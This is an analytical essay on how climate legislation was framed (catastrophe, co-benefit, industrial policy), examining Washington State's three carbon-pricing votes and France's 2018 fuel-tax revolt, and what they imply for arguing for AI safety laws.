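# Catastrophe, co-benefit and industrial-policy framing in climate legislation, and what it implies for AI safety law

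## Two ways of arguing for climate law

Supporters of a climate law can say that it lowers the chance of a disaster, or they can point to nearer gains such as jobs, clean air and cheaper energy. Framing means choosing which of these reasons to emphasize for the same measure. The United States enacted its largest climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, in August 2022, nearly three decades after President Clinton failed to get a broad energy tax through Congress. Backers of the 2022 law presented it as a bill about jobs, industry and prices. Many campaigners concluded that laws pass because of arguments like these rather than warnings of catastrophe, and some now advise people who want laws on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) to argue the same way.

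### What a carbon price does

A carbon price is a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted. A government can set the charge directly, as a tax, or issue a limited number of emission permits and let the market set their price. Burning one US gallon of petrol releases about 8.9 kg of carbon dioxide, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in *Greenhouse Gas Emissions from a Typical Passenger Vehicle*, so a price of $15 a tonne adds about 13 cents to the gallon. A typical American car emits 4.6 tonnes a year, so its owner would pay $69 a year.

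Economists have long favoured a carbon tax. According to the environmental magazine Grist, William Nordhaus of Yale compared it in 1981 with energy conservation and investment in clean technology, and judged the tax the most powerful of the three. The dirtiest plants would pay the most and so would probably close first, without officials having to choose them. Congress never enacted such a tax. Clinton's 1993 tax on the heat content of fuels was dropped before the Senate voted on it, and a 2009 bill to cap emissions and let companies trade permits passed the House but failed in the Senate.

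A law's instrument is what it does (tax, cap, subsidise, require or ban), which is separate from how its supporters argue for it. A carbon price makes dirty energy more expensive. The Inflation Reduction Act relies mostly on subsidies, including a tax credit of up to $7,500 for the buyer of a new electric car.

### Emission cuts as insurance

The catastrophe case for a carbon price owes much to the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman, who set it out formally in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) and more plainly in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011). Nobody knows well how far the planet would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Weitzman put the chance of at least 3°C at one half and the chance of at least 4.5°C at 15 percent. Many probability curves fit those two points but differ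 at higher temperatures. On a normal, bell-shaped curve, the chance of 10°C or more is below one in a million. On a Pareto curve, which falls much more slowly and so has a "fat tail", the chance is 1.4 percent, about twenty thousand times as high. Past data cannot show which curve is right, because humans have never experienced such extremes. Weitzman argued that if very bad outcomes are too likely to ignore, the main purpose of limiting emissions is to insure against them.

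Fat tails alone do not make extreme warming dominate the expected loss (the sum of every possible loss weighted by its probability). On Weitzman's Pareto curve, each doubling of the warming cuts its probability roughly eightfold, so the extremes dominate only if damage grows more than eightfold with each doubling. The standard economic models of the time used a damage formula that grew at most fourfold, and it put the loss from 10°C of warming at only 19 percent of world output. Weitzman did not believe that figure. He cited an estimate that at 11 or 12°C, more than half of today's population would live in places where, at least once a year, the heat could kill within about six hours. But he admitted that nobody knows the right formula, and that his argument favours more aggressive policy without fixing how much more, so a legislature could not use it to decide whether to charge $15 or $150.

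The word "insurance" is also a little imprecise, as *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages* (Weitzman 2010) acknowledges. Insurance pays out after a loss, whereas cutting emissions makes the loss less likely. The motorist who pays the extra 13 cents never receives a payout, and if the policy works, she won't see the damage it prevented.

Weitzman's reasoning went beyond climate. His list of other possible global catastrophes included pandemics, asteroids and "runaway rogue computers". *Four lessons from energy and climate policy for governing artificial intelligence*, a 2026 essay in the magazine Resources, applies the argument to AI. It argues that even a small chance of disaster justifies guardrails, and that some experts expect the danger within several years, whereas the worst climate risks are decades or centuries away.

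### Three framings of one measure

Supporters can argue for the same $15 carbon price in three ways. Catastrophe framing means arguing that a measure lowers the chance of a very large or irreversible disaster, including human extinction. A supporter might say: "This charge lowers the risk that our grandchildren inherit a planet they cannot live on." Co-benefit framing means arguing from the measure's other gains, such as clean air, health, lower bills or jobs: "This charge will mean cleaner air for the children who live beside the motorway." Industrial-policy framing means arguing that the measure builds domestic industry, competitiveness or secure supply: "This charge will give our own factories a reason to make the batteries we now import."

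Campaigns have used both arguments. Phenomenal World (2025) recounts that after the Paris Agreement of 2015 and the 2018 United Nations scientific report on 1.5°C of warming, advocates warned that destabilised economies and ecosystems would eventually force governments to restrict carbon. This warning appealed to present self-interest as well as fear, because investors who expect restrictions have a reason to act early. The Sunrise Movement, a youth organisation launched in 2017, talked about both the climate and thousands of jobs in renewable energy.

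Some framings suit one policy instrument better than another. Ben Beachy of the BlueGreen Alliance, which works on environmental and industrial policy, told Grist that a well-designed carbon price could bring investment and good jobs too. But supporters of a carbon price have to start by saying that prices will rise and then promise compensation, whereas a senator who offers a factory a tax credit does not. Campaigners who change their argument therefore often change their instrument as well, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two.

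Framing can change what people think of a measure or how much they care about the issue. Salience is the weight that voters give an issue relative to others. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, who ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. It also cites research that found broad support for strong AI regulation. These findings are compatible because a voter may favour a rule but never punish a politician for neglecting it. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when salience is low, elites and institutions have more say over the outcome than the public does.

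### The popular inference

One argument is that advocates of carbon pricing warned of catastrophe and lost, while advocates of the Inflation Reduction Act talked about jobs and won, so advocates of AI safety should stop leading with extinction. A climate practitioner makes much of this case in *Notes from the other existential risk* (2026), recalling that years of fearful messages produced denial and helplessness, and that people engaged more readily through everyday concerns. In *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, posted on the forum LessWrong, a technology founder gives similar advice, but only for building public pressure. He credits a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI with using catastrophic risk to win over more than a hundred British parliamentarians. An argument that fails with the public may still persuade the few hundred people who vote on a bill.

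Other writers draw lessons from the same history that have little to do with wording. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* argues that carbon pricing proved hard to enact, that progress came from a patchwork of standards, subsidies and grants, and that AI safety may need a patchwork of its own. In *Learning about climate politics from the IRA*, Ross (2022), a political scientist, describes climate politics as a conflict over who gains and who loses, which economists misread as a problem of getting prices right. If Ross is correct, presenting a carbon tax differently would change little, because the same people would still pay.

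Nate Soares, co-author of a book on the dangers of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), rejects the advice outright. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* argues that listeners notice when advocates push concerns they privately consider secondary, and that some elected officials already take the larger danger seriously. Soares adds that deepfakes and AI-assisted terrorism call for different remedies than superintelligence does. This last point goes beyond framing as defined above, because Soares fears that changing the argument will also change the measure, and that advocates will win a law that does not address the problem they set out to solve.

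### Why the comparison is confounded

People argued differently for the failed carbon prices and the Inflation Reduction Act, but the policies also differ in at least their instrument, who pays and who votes. The comparison is therefore confounded, meaning that nobody can tell which of these differences produced the result.

Even the difference in argument is less clear than the inference requires. At the Paris summit in 2015, President Obama called a carbon price "the most elegant way to drive innovation and to reduce carbon emissions". Earlier proponents had expected support from both parties because the policy relied on markets instead of public spending. Neither argument was a warning of catastrophe, and Congress still did not pass a carbon price.

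The two approaches also differ in who pays and who decides. Drivers pay a fuel tax at the pump, and France abandoned a planned rise after mass protests in 2018. The American tax credits draw on the federal budget, where few people see the cost. Washington State put carbon pricing to voters three times, whereas the Inflation Reduction Act needed only majorities in Congress. Democrats passed the Act through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple Senate majority pass budget measures. On a panel published by Phenomenal World, Skanda Amarnath of the research group Employ America gave this as one reason the Act uses financial incentives rather than regulation.

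Timing is another factor. By 2022 solar power cost less than a fifth of its 2009 price, and the price of wind turbines had fallen by more than half. The Harvard economist James Stock told Grist that in the mid-2000s the only good way to cut emissions was to use less energy. A subsidy for clean power was a weaker proposition then, however its supporters described it. In *Stop Trying to Make "IRA 2.0" Happen*, Trembath attributes the Act mainly to the unusual political and economic circumstances that the government's pandemic response created, and much less to grassroots organising.

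*Notes from the other existential risk* lists several differences between climate and AI, among them that billions of people emit carbon while a handful of companies build the most advanced AI. A safety rule for those companies would not add 13 cents to the price of anyone's petrol. Opponents might therefore be fewer, though also richer per head and easier to organise. People also expect large benefits from AI, which makes restraint harder to argue for.

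### What each kind of evidence can show

Legislative cases show the order of events and sometimes the motives behind them, but they can't show how the same legislators would have voted on the same bill after hearing a different argument. A spokesperson for Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon told Grist that "changing economies" and environmental-justice groups had persuaded him to focus on policies other than a carbon tax. This is direct testimony about one legislator, and it concerns his choice of policy more than his choice of words. Cases also show what happens to a law after it passes. According to The New Republic, a budget law of July 2025 repealed much of the Inflation Reduction Act's nearly $400 billion in climate and energy support.

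Experiments supply that second version on a small scale. Researchers can describe the $15 carbon price to two thousand people, randomly assigning half to hear about grandchildren and half to hear about clean air. If support then differs by more than chance would produce, the wording caused the difference. But the participants see no opposing advertisements, pay no charge and pass no law. A large effect would show that framing can change people's answers, but not whether the effect survives a campaign.

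Models and measurements are used to estimate what a policy does once it exists, chiefly its abatement, the emissions it prevents compared with what would have happened without it. Researchers at Berkeley and the University of Chicago simulated the American electricity sector under a carbon tax and under green subsidies, and found similar reductions in fossil fuel use by the end of the decade. Severin Borenstein, one of the researchers, warned that the result may not hold for transport. These findings matter to the argument about framing because a law that passes easily but prevents few emissions is a poor example to follow, but they cannot explain why a legislature chose one policy over the other.

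Public support for a rule does not mean that legislators will pass it. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites an October 2025 Gallup survey in which 80 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Federal policy nonetheless kept removing barriers for the industry. Such a poll can show that a majority would accept a rule, but it is weak evidence of whether voting no would hurt a legislator politically unless pollsters also ask what respondents would give up for the rule or how they rank it against rent and health care.

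## Washington State's three votes on carbon pricing

Washington State's voters rejected a carbon tax in 2016 and a carbon fee in 2018, then voted in 2024 to keep a carbon price that their legislature had enacted in the meantime. Politics rarely offers repeated trials, but these votes come fairly close, because they took place in one state within eight years and the first two measures started at the same $15 a tonne. *Climate Levy, Informational Messages, Acceptability, and Treatment Effects of Framing Effectiveness* (Carattini 2018), the registration of an experiment on the second vote, identifies only three earlier votes of this kind anywhere, two in Switzerland and the 2016 vote in Washington, all of which failed.

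### The 2016 tax swap

Yoram Bauman, an economist, led the first campaign through a small group, Carbon Washington. Its Initiative 732 (I-732) would have set a carbon tax of $15 a tonne, rising to $25 after six months and then by 3.5 percent a year to $100. At $25, the tax would have come to about 22 cents on a gallon of petrol. The state would have returned the money by cutting the sales tax from 6.5 to 5.5 percent, almost abolishing a tax on manufacturers, and adding a quarter to the federal Earned Income Tax Credit for low-paid workers. Carbon Washington hoped this design would attract moderates and conservatives as well as liberals, according to *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?* (Anderson, Marinescu and Shor, 2019), the most detailed study of the two failed initiatives.

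The group surprised most people by collecting more than 350,000 signatures and putting I-732 on the ballot. The Alliance for Jobs and Clean Energy was a larger force in the state's climate politics, and its members included the Sierra Club, the AFL-CIO union federation and many social-justice groups. It proposed a compromise, but the talks broke down, and most of its members then opposed I-732 or, like the Sierra Club, declined to support it.

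Anderson and colleagues give four reasons for this. Alliance members feared that the tax swap would lose money and endanger other programmes, wanted the revenue spent on green jobs and on helping poorer communities adapt to climate change, believed that such spending polled better, and felt that Bauman had not consulted them. The worry about lost money was hard to settle because the forecasts conflicted. According to Ballotpedia's *Washington Carbon Emission Tax (2016)*, the state's budget office expected a loss of $200 million a year, Carbon Washington expected a gain of $240 to $350 million, and the Sightline Institute, a regional think tank, expected a loss of $78 million, which it called close to neutral. All four complaints concern the design of the tax or who took part in designing it, not the reasons Carbon Washington gave for taxing carbon.

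I-732 lost, with 40.75 percent in favour. The official label did little to promote it. The Washington Secretary of State's *November 8, 2016 General Election Results* (2016) lists it with the words "Initiative Measure No. 732 concerns taxes."

I-732's supporters raised more than its opponents, so lack of money does not explain the defeat. Ballotpedia's *Contributions to Washington ballot measure campaigns* puts contributions at $3.05 million for the measure and $1.42 million against. Anderson and colleagues give a slightly higher figure for the supporters, but they also take it from Ballotpedia, so their figure is not independent confirmation. The largest opponent they list is Kaiser Aluminum, which spent $450,000.

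### The 2018 pollution fee

The Alliance then wrote its own measure, Initiative 1631 (I-1631). Vox (2018) judged that its backers were trying to do almost everything the opposite way from I-732. The charge would start at $15 a tonne in 2020 and rise by $2 a year until the state met its emissions targets. Seventy percent of the revenue would go to clean air and energy projects, 25 percent to water and forests, and 5 percent to communities, with none returned as tax cuts. A public board would oversee the spending. Pollsters had encouraged investing the revenue rather than returning it. David Metz, whose firm polled on the subject, said in the Kent Reporter's *Exit poll indicates Washington voters still support climate change action* that voters had consistently been "much more enthusiastic about investing revenue" than about dividends.

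The wording also changed. The ballot text described "pollution fees" on sources of greenhouse gases, and Anderson and colleagues report that the Alliance hoped to gain by avoiding the word "tax". Naked Capitalism's *Don't Call It a Tax* (2018) refers to the initiative as the Protect Washington Act. The fee fell on "large emitters" such as refineries, power plants and fuel sellers, which let supporters present it as a charge on polluters. The Alliance sought to tie carbon regulation to green jobs, better health and help for disadvantaged communities. I-1631 was therefore mainly a co-benefit campaign in its design and ballot wording, although the text also included a promise to address climate impacts. Its television advertising may have emphasized climate more than the ballot did.

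Opponents had a simpler message. Their website said that I-1631 "Imposes a New $2.3 Billion Energy Tax on Washington Consumers". They also outspent supporters by $31.6 million to $16.4 million, according to Anderson and colleagues, who again used Ballotpedia's totals. Three oil companies (BP America, Phillips 66 and Andeavor) supplied more than four-fifths of the opposition's money. Among supporters, the Nature Conservancy gave $3.4 million, and Bill Gates and Michael Bloomberg gave $1 million each. I-1631 received 43.44 percent of the vote, 2.7 points more than its predecessor.

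### Ideology and the energy bill

Anderson and colleagues compared the results of both votes in 6,038 precincts. To measure each precinct's politics independently of the carbon votes, they combined its results on twelve other ballot measures, including gun control and the minimum wage, into a single score running from most liberal to most conservative. That score accounted for 91 percent of the variation in support for carbon pricing across precincts, compared with 87 percent for the Republican share of the 2016 presidential vote. Support fell by 81 percentage points between the most liberal and the most conservative precinct.

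The 91 percent describes why precincts differed from each other, but not why the average precinct voted no. For that, Anderson and colleagues looked at energy prices. They used car commuting and house sizes to estimate that either measure would cost the average person $266 a year, based on an average charge of about $50 a tonne over the life of the policy. The estimated cost varied little between precincts, so it could not explain much of the difference in support between liberal and conservative ones. But among otherwise similar precincts, those with more drivers and bigger homes supported carbon pricing less.

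This pattern let them express the votes in dollars. They estimated that the average voter in 2016 would have paid $347 a year to avoid I-732. Energy costs accounted for $266 of that, and most of the remaining $80 or so reflected dislike of the rest of the package, including the sales-tax cut meant to offset them. In 2018 the green spending was worth about $16 to the average voter. Voters apparently did not believe the money would come back to them, or did not care for what it would buy.

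The dollar figures depend on the strong assumption that, after controlling for income, age, politics and similar factors, commuting and house size affected votes only through energy costs. People who drive to work from large houses may dislike carbon taxes for other reasons, and Anderson and colleagues warn that this would change their estimates. In the abstract of the journal version, Anderson, Marinescu and Shor (2023) claimed only that expected energy costs "partly" explained the average voter's opposition.

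The comparison between the two initiatives is more reliable because it uses actual votes. Liberal precincts preferred the green-spending version and conservative ones preferred the tax swap. In the most liberal tenth of the electorate, support rose by 12.5 points between 2016 and 2018. If every precinct in the more liberal 60 percent of the electorate had moved by that much, I-1631 would still have finished at 47.6 percent. Conservatives had given I-732 so little support that losing some of it reduced the Alliance's vote share by less than a point. The Alliance was right that progressives mattered more, but there were too few enthusiastic progressives to pass I-1631.

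Anderson and colleagues also applied Washington's voting patterns to the other 49 states. Massachusetts was the best prospect among states that allow citizens' initiatives, with forecast support of 49.1 percent for a measure like I-1631.

### How much the campaigns cost

A survey by Anderson and colleagues, taken on the eve and the day of the 2018 election, had suggested something very different. They recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and showed them a question based on I-1631's ballot text. Respondents in Washington said how they expected to vote, and those elsewhere said how they would vote on such a measure in their own state. After the responses were weighted to match the 2018 electorate, 67 percent nationally said yes. Modelled support exceeded 65 percent in every state, including Wyoming and Idaho.

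Washington respondents were 20 points less likely to support the fee than people elsewhere with the same ideology and demographic background. To check whether Washingtonians were less supportive of environmental policy in general, Anderson and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design, which compares one gap with another. They measured the gap between Washington and the other states on eleven other environmental questions, such as whether the United States should rejoin the Kyoto climate treaty. Those gaps ranged from about 5 points less support in Washington to 8 points more. Subtracting each of these gaps from the gap on the carbon fee left a shortfall of 15 to 25 points specific to the fee. They then repeated the calculation with every other state in Washington's place, and Washington's result was still at the extreme. They attributed the shortfall to the two campaigns and the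 experience of a real vote.

This comparison is clever, but nobody in the study answered the question both before and after the campaigns, so other states have to stand in for a Washington that never held a vote. The statistical margin alone allows for a fall of about 10 to 30 points. The sample also leaned too far towards supporters, since it overpredicted the yes vote even in Washington. The only published poll that Anderson and colleagues could find, an Elway poll of just 400 people a month before the election, had 50 percent for I-1631, 36 percent against and 14 percent undecided, which suggests a smaller late drop in support. The abstract of the 2023 version repeats the finding about ideology but does not mention the 20 points. It seems likely that support fell under pressure, and 20 points is one estimate of the size of the fall.

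The design also cannot separate the possible causes. Opponents told voters that the "fee" was a tax. Voters who would actually have to pay may have been more cautious than people answering a hypothetical question. Opponents also spent twice as much as supporters, and Anderson and colleagues cite research on California ballot measures in which an initiative that starts at 51 percent support ends at 40 percent when opponents have that advantage. The national figure of 67 percent probably reflects the support that favourable wording attracts when people hear no opposing arguments.

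Other evidence from the same vote suggests that information could still help. *Voting and information* (Carattini, Chatterjee and Cherry, 2025) examined precinct results after voters in randomly selected precincts received information about the carbon fee. The information raised support at the ballot box, mainly when it centred on the earmarking of the revenue. The effect was stronger in precincts that were relatively opposed and in those where the media had questioned whether carbon taxes work. This evidence is unusually good because it combines random assignment with real votes. However, voters responded mainly to an explanation of where the money would go, which is part of the policy instrument itself. Advocates could not have given the same explanation for I-732, because it had no such fund.

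### The legislature's turn

Before the 2018 vote on I-1631, Governor Jay Inslee thought the public was more likely than the legislature to pass a carbon price. "Frequently, the public transforms faster than politicians recognize," he said in an article carried by Naked Capitalism. A bill sponsored by a legislator named Carlyle had fallen short that March, and the Quinault tribe's policy representative told Grist that it had not met the tribe's needs. But voters rejected I-1631, and the legislature later passed the Climate Commitment Act without a referendum. Inslee signed it on 17 May 2021.

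Under the Act's cap-and-invest programme, the state limits total emissions, sells permits to emit, and spends the proceeds on named programmes. Shimberg and Miller (2021), in *Carbon Pricing at the State Level*, put its goal at a 95 percent cut from 1990 levels by 2050 and the expected revenue at more than $4 billion. Washington was the second state, after California, to cap emissions across its whole economy.

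The bill's sponsors had to win over the kind of groups that had split in 2016, and did so largely through the law's details. One dispute concerned offsets, which are credits for emission cuts made elsewhere that a company can hand in instead of permits. In California, offsets come on top of the permits, so they let companies under the cap pollute more. Washington withdraws a permit whenever a company uses an offset. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, credits this rule with softening the left's opposition, and describes a wider bargain in which the carbon revenue helped pay for transport projects and cleaner air. In a concession to industry, the state gives roughly half of all permits free to utilities and some industries, according to *(Re)explaining Washington's Climate Commitment Act* (Moore 2024).

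The energy newsletter Volts noted in 2021 that Washington lawmakers had already passed separate measures on electricity, transport, buildings and fuels, including a clean fuel standard that passed on the third attempt. It also said that left-leaning policy circles had largely abandoned carbon pricing in favour of standards and public investment. Washington added its carbon price to the measures it already had, and tied the revenue to projects that legislators wanted.

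### The 2024 repeal vote

The programme began in January 2023 and covers about three-quarters of the state's emissions. It raised $2.2 billion in its first year, Grist reported, and paid for free travel on buses, light rail and ferries for anyone aged 18 or under. Permits cost more at first than in other American carbon markets, and drivers bore some of the cost.

A political committee called Let's Go Washington, with the support of the state Republican Party, put repeal of the Act on the November 2024 ballot as Initiative 2117 (I-2117). The initiative would also have barred the state from adopting any new carbon tax or cap-and-invest programme, as the Sightline Institute explained. The campaign focused on petrol prices. Let's Go Washington held events at filling stations where drivers could buy discounted fuel, according to the energy news site Canary Media. The state's ecology department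 estimated that the carbon market had added roughly 10 to 20 cents a gallon, but cautioned that other influences were hard to separate out. The law's defenders replied that oil companies kept their profit margins hidden, so nobody could tell how much of the rise the law had caused.

That estimate is close to the about 13 cents a gallon that I-1631 would have cost drivers at the start. This time voters kept the carbon price, 62 percent to 38, according to *Cap-and-Invest* in the newsletter Carbon Risk (2026).

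| Year | Measure | Effect of a yes vote | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | I-732 | Start a carbon tax, return the money in tax cuts | 41% | 59% |
| 2018 | I-1631 | Start a carbon fee, spend the money on green projects | 43% | 57% |
| 2024 | I-2117 | End the existing carbon price | 38% | 62% |

### Why the result reversed

Washington's voters rejected ballot measures to put a price on carbon in 2016 and 2018, then rejected a measure to repeal the state's carbon price in 2024. They kept the existing policy all three times, which makes it harder to credit the 2024 result to a better argument.

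Political scientists have long suspected that unsure voters tend to reject ballot measures, because they know what they have and do not know what they would get. In 2018, 43.4 percent voted to start a carbon price, and in 2024, 38 percent voted to end one. If the electorate stayed the same and the two groups did not overlap, the remaining 18.6 percent voted no both times. If those people simply preferred to leave things alone, they account for the entire reversal, and no voter need have changed their mind about carbon pricing. This only illustrates how few cautious voters it would take, because the electorate did change between the 2018 midterm and the 2024 presidential election.

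Carattini, Fletcher and colleagues (2025), in *Experiencing Carbon Pricing*, instead attribute the rise in support to voters' experience of the programme. They compared votes in small census areas and found that support rose across the political spectrum after the programme began. Votes alone cannot show which explanation is right, because a no vote meant opposite things in different years. Their survey provides better evidence. It found that Washington voters had become more favourable to the cap-and-invest policy they had lived with, while their support for carbon pricing in general, and for other climate policies, had not changed. A habit of voting no would not produce that result. Attachment to whatever law is already in force might, and it is hard to distinguish from satisfaction with the law's results.

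If experience did matter, visible spending is the most likely reason. Voters had put almost no value on the public investment that I-1631 promised, but by 2024 the money was paying for bus rides. Yet Grist doubted that students using free transit cards thought about the carbon programme that paid for them. A benefit wins votes for a law only if people know where it comes from, and the 2018 field experiment suggests that many people had to be told.

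Voters in 2024 may also have been judging a cheaper policy than the one that provoked the repeal campaign. Resources for the Future's *Considerations for Washington's Linkage Negotiations with California and Québec* reports that high early permit prices were part of the reason for I-2117, and that prices dropped to near the legal minimum after its introduction. Companies have less reason to buy permits that voters may soon abolish, so the threat of repeal may itself have lowered prices and weakened the best argument for repeal.

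Campaign spending does not explain the results well. Supporters outspent opponents by about two to one in 2016 and lost. In 2018 opponents had the advantage by about the same ratio, yet the yes share rose slightly. Oil company spending may well have kept I-1631 from doing better, but an evenly funded campaign would have had to gain nearly seven points to pass it.

Framing does not explain the results much better. The change from "tax" to "pollution fee" coincided with a new use for the money, a broader coalition and a far better-funded opposition, and the yes vote rose by 2.7 points. Opponents of carbon pricing campaigned on energy costs in both 2018 and 2024, but won only in 2018. Catastrophe framing was hardly tested. Bauman built I-732 around a tax swap and the Alliance built I-1631 around clean energy and health, so neither defeat is evidence that warnings of disaster fail with voters.

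## France's 2018 fuel-tax revolt

French drivers revolted against the country's carbon tax in November 2018, almost five years after it took effect, and within weeks the government dropped every planned increase. Washington's voters had kept their carbon price after nearly two years of it, but France never held a public vote on its tax. Parliament added the tax to existing fuel taxes in 2014, at €7 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and had raised it to €44.60 by 2018, about three times the starting rate in Washington's failed initiatives.

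### A third attempt, made quietly

The Constitutional Council, which can strike down French laws before they take effect, had blocked two earlier carbon taxes. In 2000 it objected that the tax covered electricity, although French power stations emit very little carbon dioxide. The 2009 plan would have charged €17 a tonne and returned everything households paid, as an equal tax credit or, for people who owed no income tax, a "green cheque". The Council rejected it because exemptions left more than half the country's emissions untaxed. This history comes from *La fiscalité environnementale au défi de l'urgence climatique* (2019), a study by the Conseil des prélèvements obligatoires, an independent public body that examines taxes.

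In 2014 the government tried to avoid a third defeat by placing a "carbon component" inside the existing taxes on motor fuel, heating oil and gas. The Council never examined the article, but this version contained no direct payments to households. Ministers presented €3 billion of the revenue as funding a tax credit for employers, and €1 billion as funding lower value added tax (VAT) on home renovation and social housing.

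Few people noticed the tax at first, because oil was getting cheaper. The economists de Perthuis and Faure (2018), in *Projet de loi de finances 2019*, complain that the finance ministry collected the money quietly while successive governments avoided explaining the tax, or undermined it by calling green taxes "punitive". In late 2017, a few months after Emmanuel Macron became president, Parliament voted with little fuss to speed up the increases. The rate rose from €30.50 to €44.60 in January 2018. It was then due to rise to €55 in 2019, €65.40 in 2020, €75.80 in 2021 and €86.20 in 2022, according to the tax-news site LégiFiscal.

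### Six cents on a litre of diesel

The increase due in January 2019 had two parts. The carbon component would rise by €10.40 a tonne, which affected every fossil fuel. The government was also raising the tax on diesel towards the higher tax on petrol, which de Perthuis and Faure call a catch-up. The Conseil des prélèvements obligatoires gives the carbon dioxide in a litre of each fuel, and de Perthuis and Faure give the total increase at the pump, so we can calculate how much each part would add per litre.

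| | Diesel | Petrol |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide per litre | 2.651 kg | 2.287 kg |
| Carbon increase of €10.40 a tonne | 2.76 cents | 2.38 cents |
| Diesel catch-up | 2.60 cents | none |
| VAT at 20 percent on the increase | 1.07 cents | 0.48 cents |
| Total per litre | 6.43 cents | 2.86 cents |

Almost half of the increase on diesel was therefore meant to reduce local air pollution, not carbon emissions. De Perthuis and Faure warn that this catch-up could raise carbon emissions if drivers switched to petrol cars, which emit more per kilometre.

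A care worker who lives in a village and drives 20,000 km a year in a diesel car that uses 6 litres per 100 km would buy 1,200 litres a year. The January increase would cost her €77 a year, of which €40 is carbon tax and €37 is the catch-up. By 2022 the full schedule would cost her about €270 a year more than in 2018. A colleague who takes the metro to work in Lyon would pay nothing extra for commuting.

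The €77 would come on top of a much larger increase. Between September 2017 and September 2018, the pump price of diesel rose from €1.22 to €1.48 a litre, which cost this driver about €310 more a year. Energy taxes accounted for 7.6 cents of the rise, and higher oil prices for most of the rest.

Poorer households bear more of this burden relative to their income. Didier Migaud, who chaired the Conseil des prélèvements obligatoires, told a parliamentary committee that the poorest fifth of households spent 7.2 percent of their income on energy taxes and the richest fifth 2.1 percent, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 103* (2019). The Cour des comptes, the state auditor, puts the shares at 3.9 and 1.1 percent in *La place de la fiscalité de l’énergie dans la politique énergétique* (2024). By both estimates, the poorest fifth pay about three and a half times as large a share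 as the richest. Migaud added that low-income households in the countryside and in towns of up to 20,000 people were the most exposed. He estimated that raising the tax again, to €100 a tonne by 2030, would cost the average household just €13 a year, but this average does not show how much more exposed those households are.

### From petition to cancellation

The revolt began with an online petition against fuel prices. On 17 November 2018, protesters across France blocked roundabouts and motorway tolls, wearing the yellow high-visibility vests that French drivers must keep in their cars. Over the following weeks, hundreds of thousands of people took part, and protesters marched in Paris every Saturday. Their complaints soon spread from fuel prices to the cost of living and the country's elites and institutions.

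On 4 December, Prime Minister Édouard Philippe announced a six-month moratorium on the 2019 fuel-tax increase. The next day, the government cancelled the increase altogether, including the diesel catch-up. According to an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the Senate's version of the budget froze fuel taxes at their 2018 rates and deleted the scheduled increases up to 2022. The final budget law did the same.

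The usual estimate of the cost to the 2019 budget is about €4 billion. Forecasts in the Conseil des prélèvements obligatoires study imply €3.0 billion for the carbon and diesel increases. The government also suspended a plan to end a tax break on diesel for construction machinery. De Perthuis and Faure had expected that plan to raise €1 billion, which brings the total to the usual estimate. The same forecasts imply that the cancelled fuel-tax increases would have raised about €28 billion between 2019 and 2022. Actual revenue would have been lower, because the forecasts assumed that higher prices would not reduce fuel use.

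*Amendement n° CF241* (de Courson, 2018) proposed that the government report within a year on the consequences of the tax freeze, but the amendment lapsed. In 2024 the Cour des comptes found that the administration had never worked out whether other rules and incentives would make up for the frozen tax.

The rate appears to have stayed at €44.60 up to late 2026. The Ministère de la Transition écologique (2026) calls the carbon component "informal" in its guide to that year's energy taxes, and the law sets amounts per unit of fuel, not per tonne of carbon dioxide. Taxes on particular fuels have still changed. The 2024 budget doubled the tax on natural gas, and during the debate on the 2026 budget the Senate voted to add another €4.40 per megawatt-hour while cutting the tax on household electricity. That increase is about €24 a tonne, more than twice the 2019 increase that drivers had refused.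 An amendment was proposed in the Assemblée nationale to reverse it, on the grounds that it was rushed and would hit every household regardless of income. The European Union has delayed its own carbon price on heating and road fuel.

### A dividend that few people believed in

Many economists thought France had made an avoidable mistake by keeping the money. They favour a "tax and dividend", which returns carbon-tax revenue to the public in equal payments. Douenne and Fabre (2020), in *Yellow Vests, Carbon Tax Aversion, and Biased Beliefs*, tested how the French would respond to one. In February and March 2019, while the protests continued, they surveyed 3,002 people chosen to match the population demographically. They proposed raising the carbon tax by €50 a tonne and paying every adult €110 a year. Only 10 percent approved, while 70 percent disapproved.

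Douenne and Fabre combined two large national surveys of household spending and driving, calculated how much more each household would pay for energy, and subtracted the dividend. About 70 percent of households would gain, but only 14 percent of respondents expected to, while 22 percent expected no difference and 64 percent expected to lose. The average household would gain €24 a year per "consumption unit", a measure that adjusts for household size, but the average respondent expected to lose €89. Even if nobody cut their energy use, 77 percent of respondents would have been too pessimistic.

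Some of the pessimists were right. The tax described to survey respondents would add 13 cents to a litre of diesel, which would cost the care worker €156 a year. If she lives alone, her €110 dividend would not cover the added cost of her motor fuel, let alone her heating. If she shares the house and the car with another adult, their two dividends would leave them €64 ahead before the added cost of heating.

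Douenne and Fabre then tried to correct the mistakes. They asked respondents about their heating, their home and their driving, and told two-thirds of them whether a household like theirs would probably win or lose, adding that such predictions were right five times out of six. Only 12 percent of those who expected to lose changed their minds when told they would probably win, while 82 percent of those who expected to win changed theirs when told they would probably lose. The second group was small, so the true share could be anywhere from 65 to 91 percent.

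The prediction was wrong in one case in six, so a respondent might reasonably suspect that hers was one of them. Douenne and Fabre checked this by looking only at households with gains or losses so large that the prediction was right 99 percent of the time. The pattern was the same, so the doubters did not simply know their own finances better than the researchers did.

General information about the policy did little better. Telling a random half of the sample that the reform would help the poorest households had no overall effect on whether people believed it, but it made those who most exaggerated their own losses 13 points more likely to think the reform would hurt the poor. Telling people that scientists consider a carbon tax effective against pollution raised belief in its effectiveness by about 5 points, but only 17 percent of the whole sample believed it was effective.

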